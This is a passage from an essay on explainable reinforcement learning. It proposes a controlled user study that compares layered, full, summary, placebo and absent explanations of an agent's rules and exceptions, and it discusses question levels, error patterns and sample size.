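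An explanation may also be at the wrong level for the question. For example, "move closer to the drop-off" doesn't tell someone whether the delivery robot will go left or down. In an exploratory study, *CausalXRL* (2026), participants who had a local causal model of a game agent answered multiple-choice questions about its strategy more accurately. This fits the idea that extra detail helps when it is relevant to the question, though the study was not designed to establish that.

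Missing information seems to explain the result for the conversational robot better than short exposure does, but the sample could also have been too small to show a real benefit.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

A decisive experiment would use one agent and one set of facts, and change only how readers receive them. Suppose a larger version of the delivery robot follows a few general rules with 20 exceptions. Participants could receive one of five versions:

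| Version | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Layered | General rules, with a flag on each rule that has exceptions and the details one click away |
| Full list | The same rules and exceptions on one page |
| Short summary | A flat text as long as the layered version's top level |
| Placebo | A text of that length with no useful information |
| None | No explanation |

Comparing the layered version with the full list would isolate the effect of the levels, since both contain the same facts. Comparing the layered version with the short summary would show whether access to the details helps. The placebo would show how much of people's satisfaction comes from merely receiving an explanation. The wording, the familiarity of the terms and the time limit would have to be the same in every condition.

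The questions should cover several levels too. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends asking people to predict an agent's next action, its current subgoal and its final goal. Questions about subgoals suit hierarchical explanations well, but the next-action questions should include exceptions, because those are the cases where a short summary is most likely to mislead. Experiments should also use more than one kind of task, since difficulty can vary widely between them. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people found it much harder to work out how a changed input would affect a recommendation than to spot an error, and took about three times as long.

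It would also help to record which wrong answers people give, because an explanation that misleads people in the same way has a different problem from one that leaves them guessing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to identify the goals of game agents, and users of one method consistently mistook one goal for another.

Participants could make predictions before and after reading the explanation, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Repeating the test over several sessions, with one predictable agent and one less predictable one, would show whether exposure and unpredictability matter as much as Nigro and colleagues suspect. The participants must be people, because language models used in their place can bypass the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*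 (2026) examines.

The sample would need to be much larger than in past studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct, the researchers would need about 350 independent answers for each version, compared with 40 in the robot study. Several answers from one person count for less than the same number from different people.

If the argument for hierarchy is right, readers of the layered version should predict the exceptions better than readers of the short summary, and about as well as readers of the full list but in less time. Recording which details readers of the layered version opened would show whether their mistakes came from not seeing the exceptions or from misunderstanding them.
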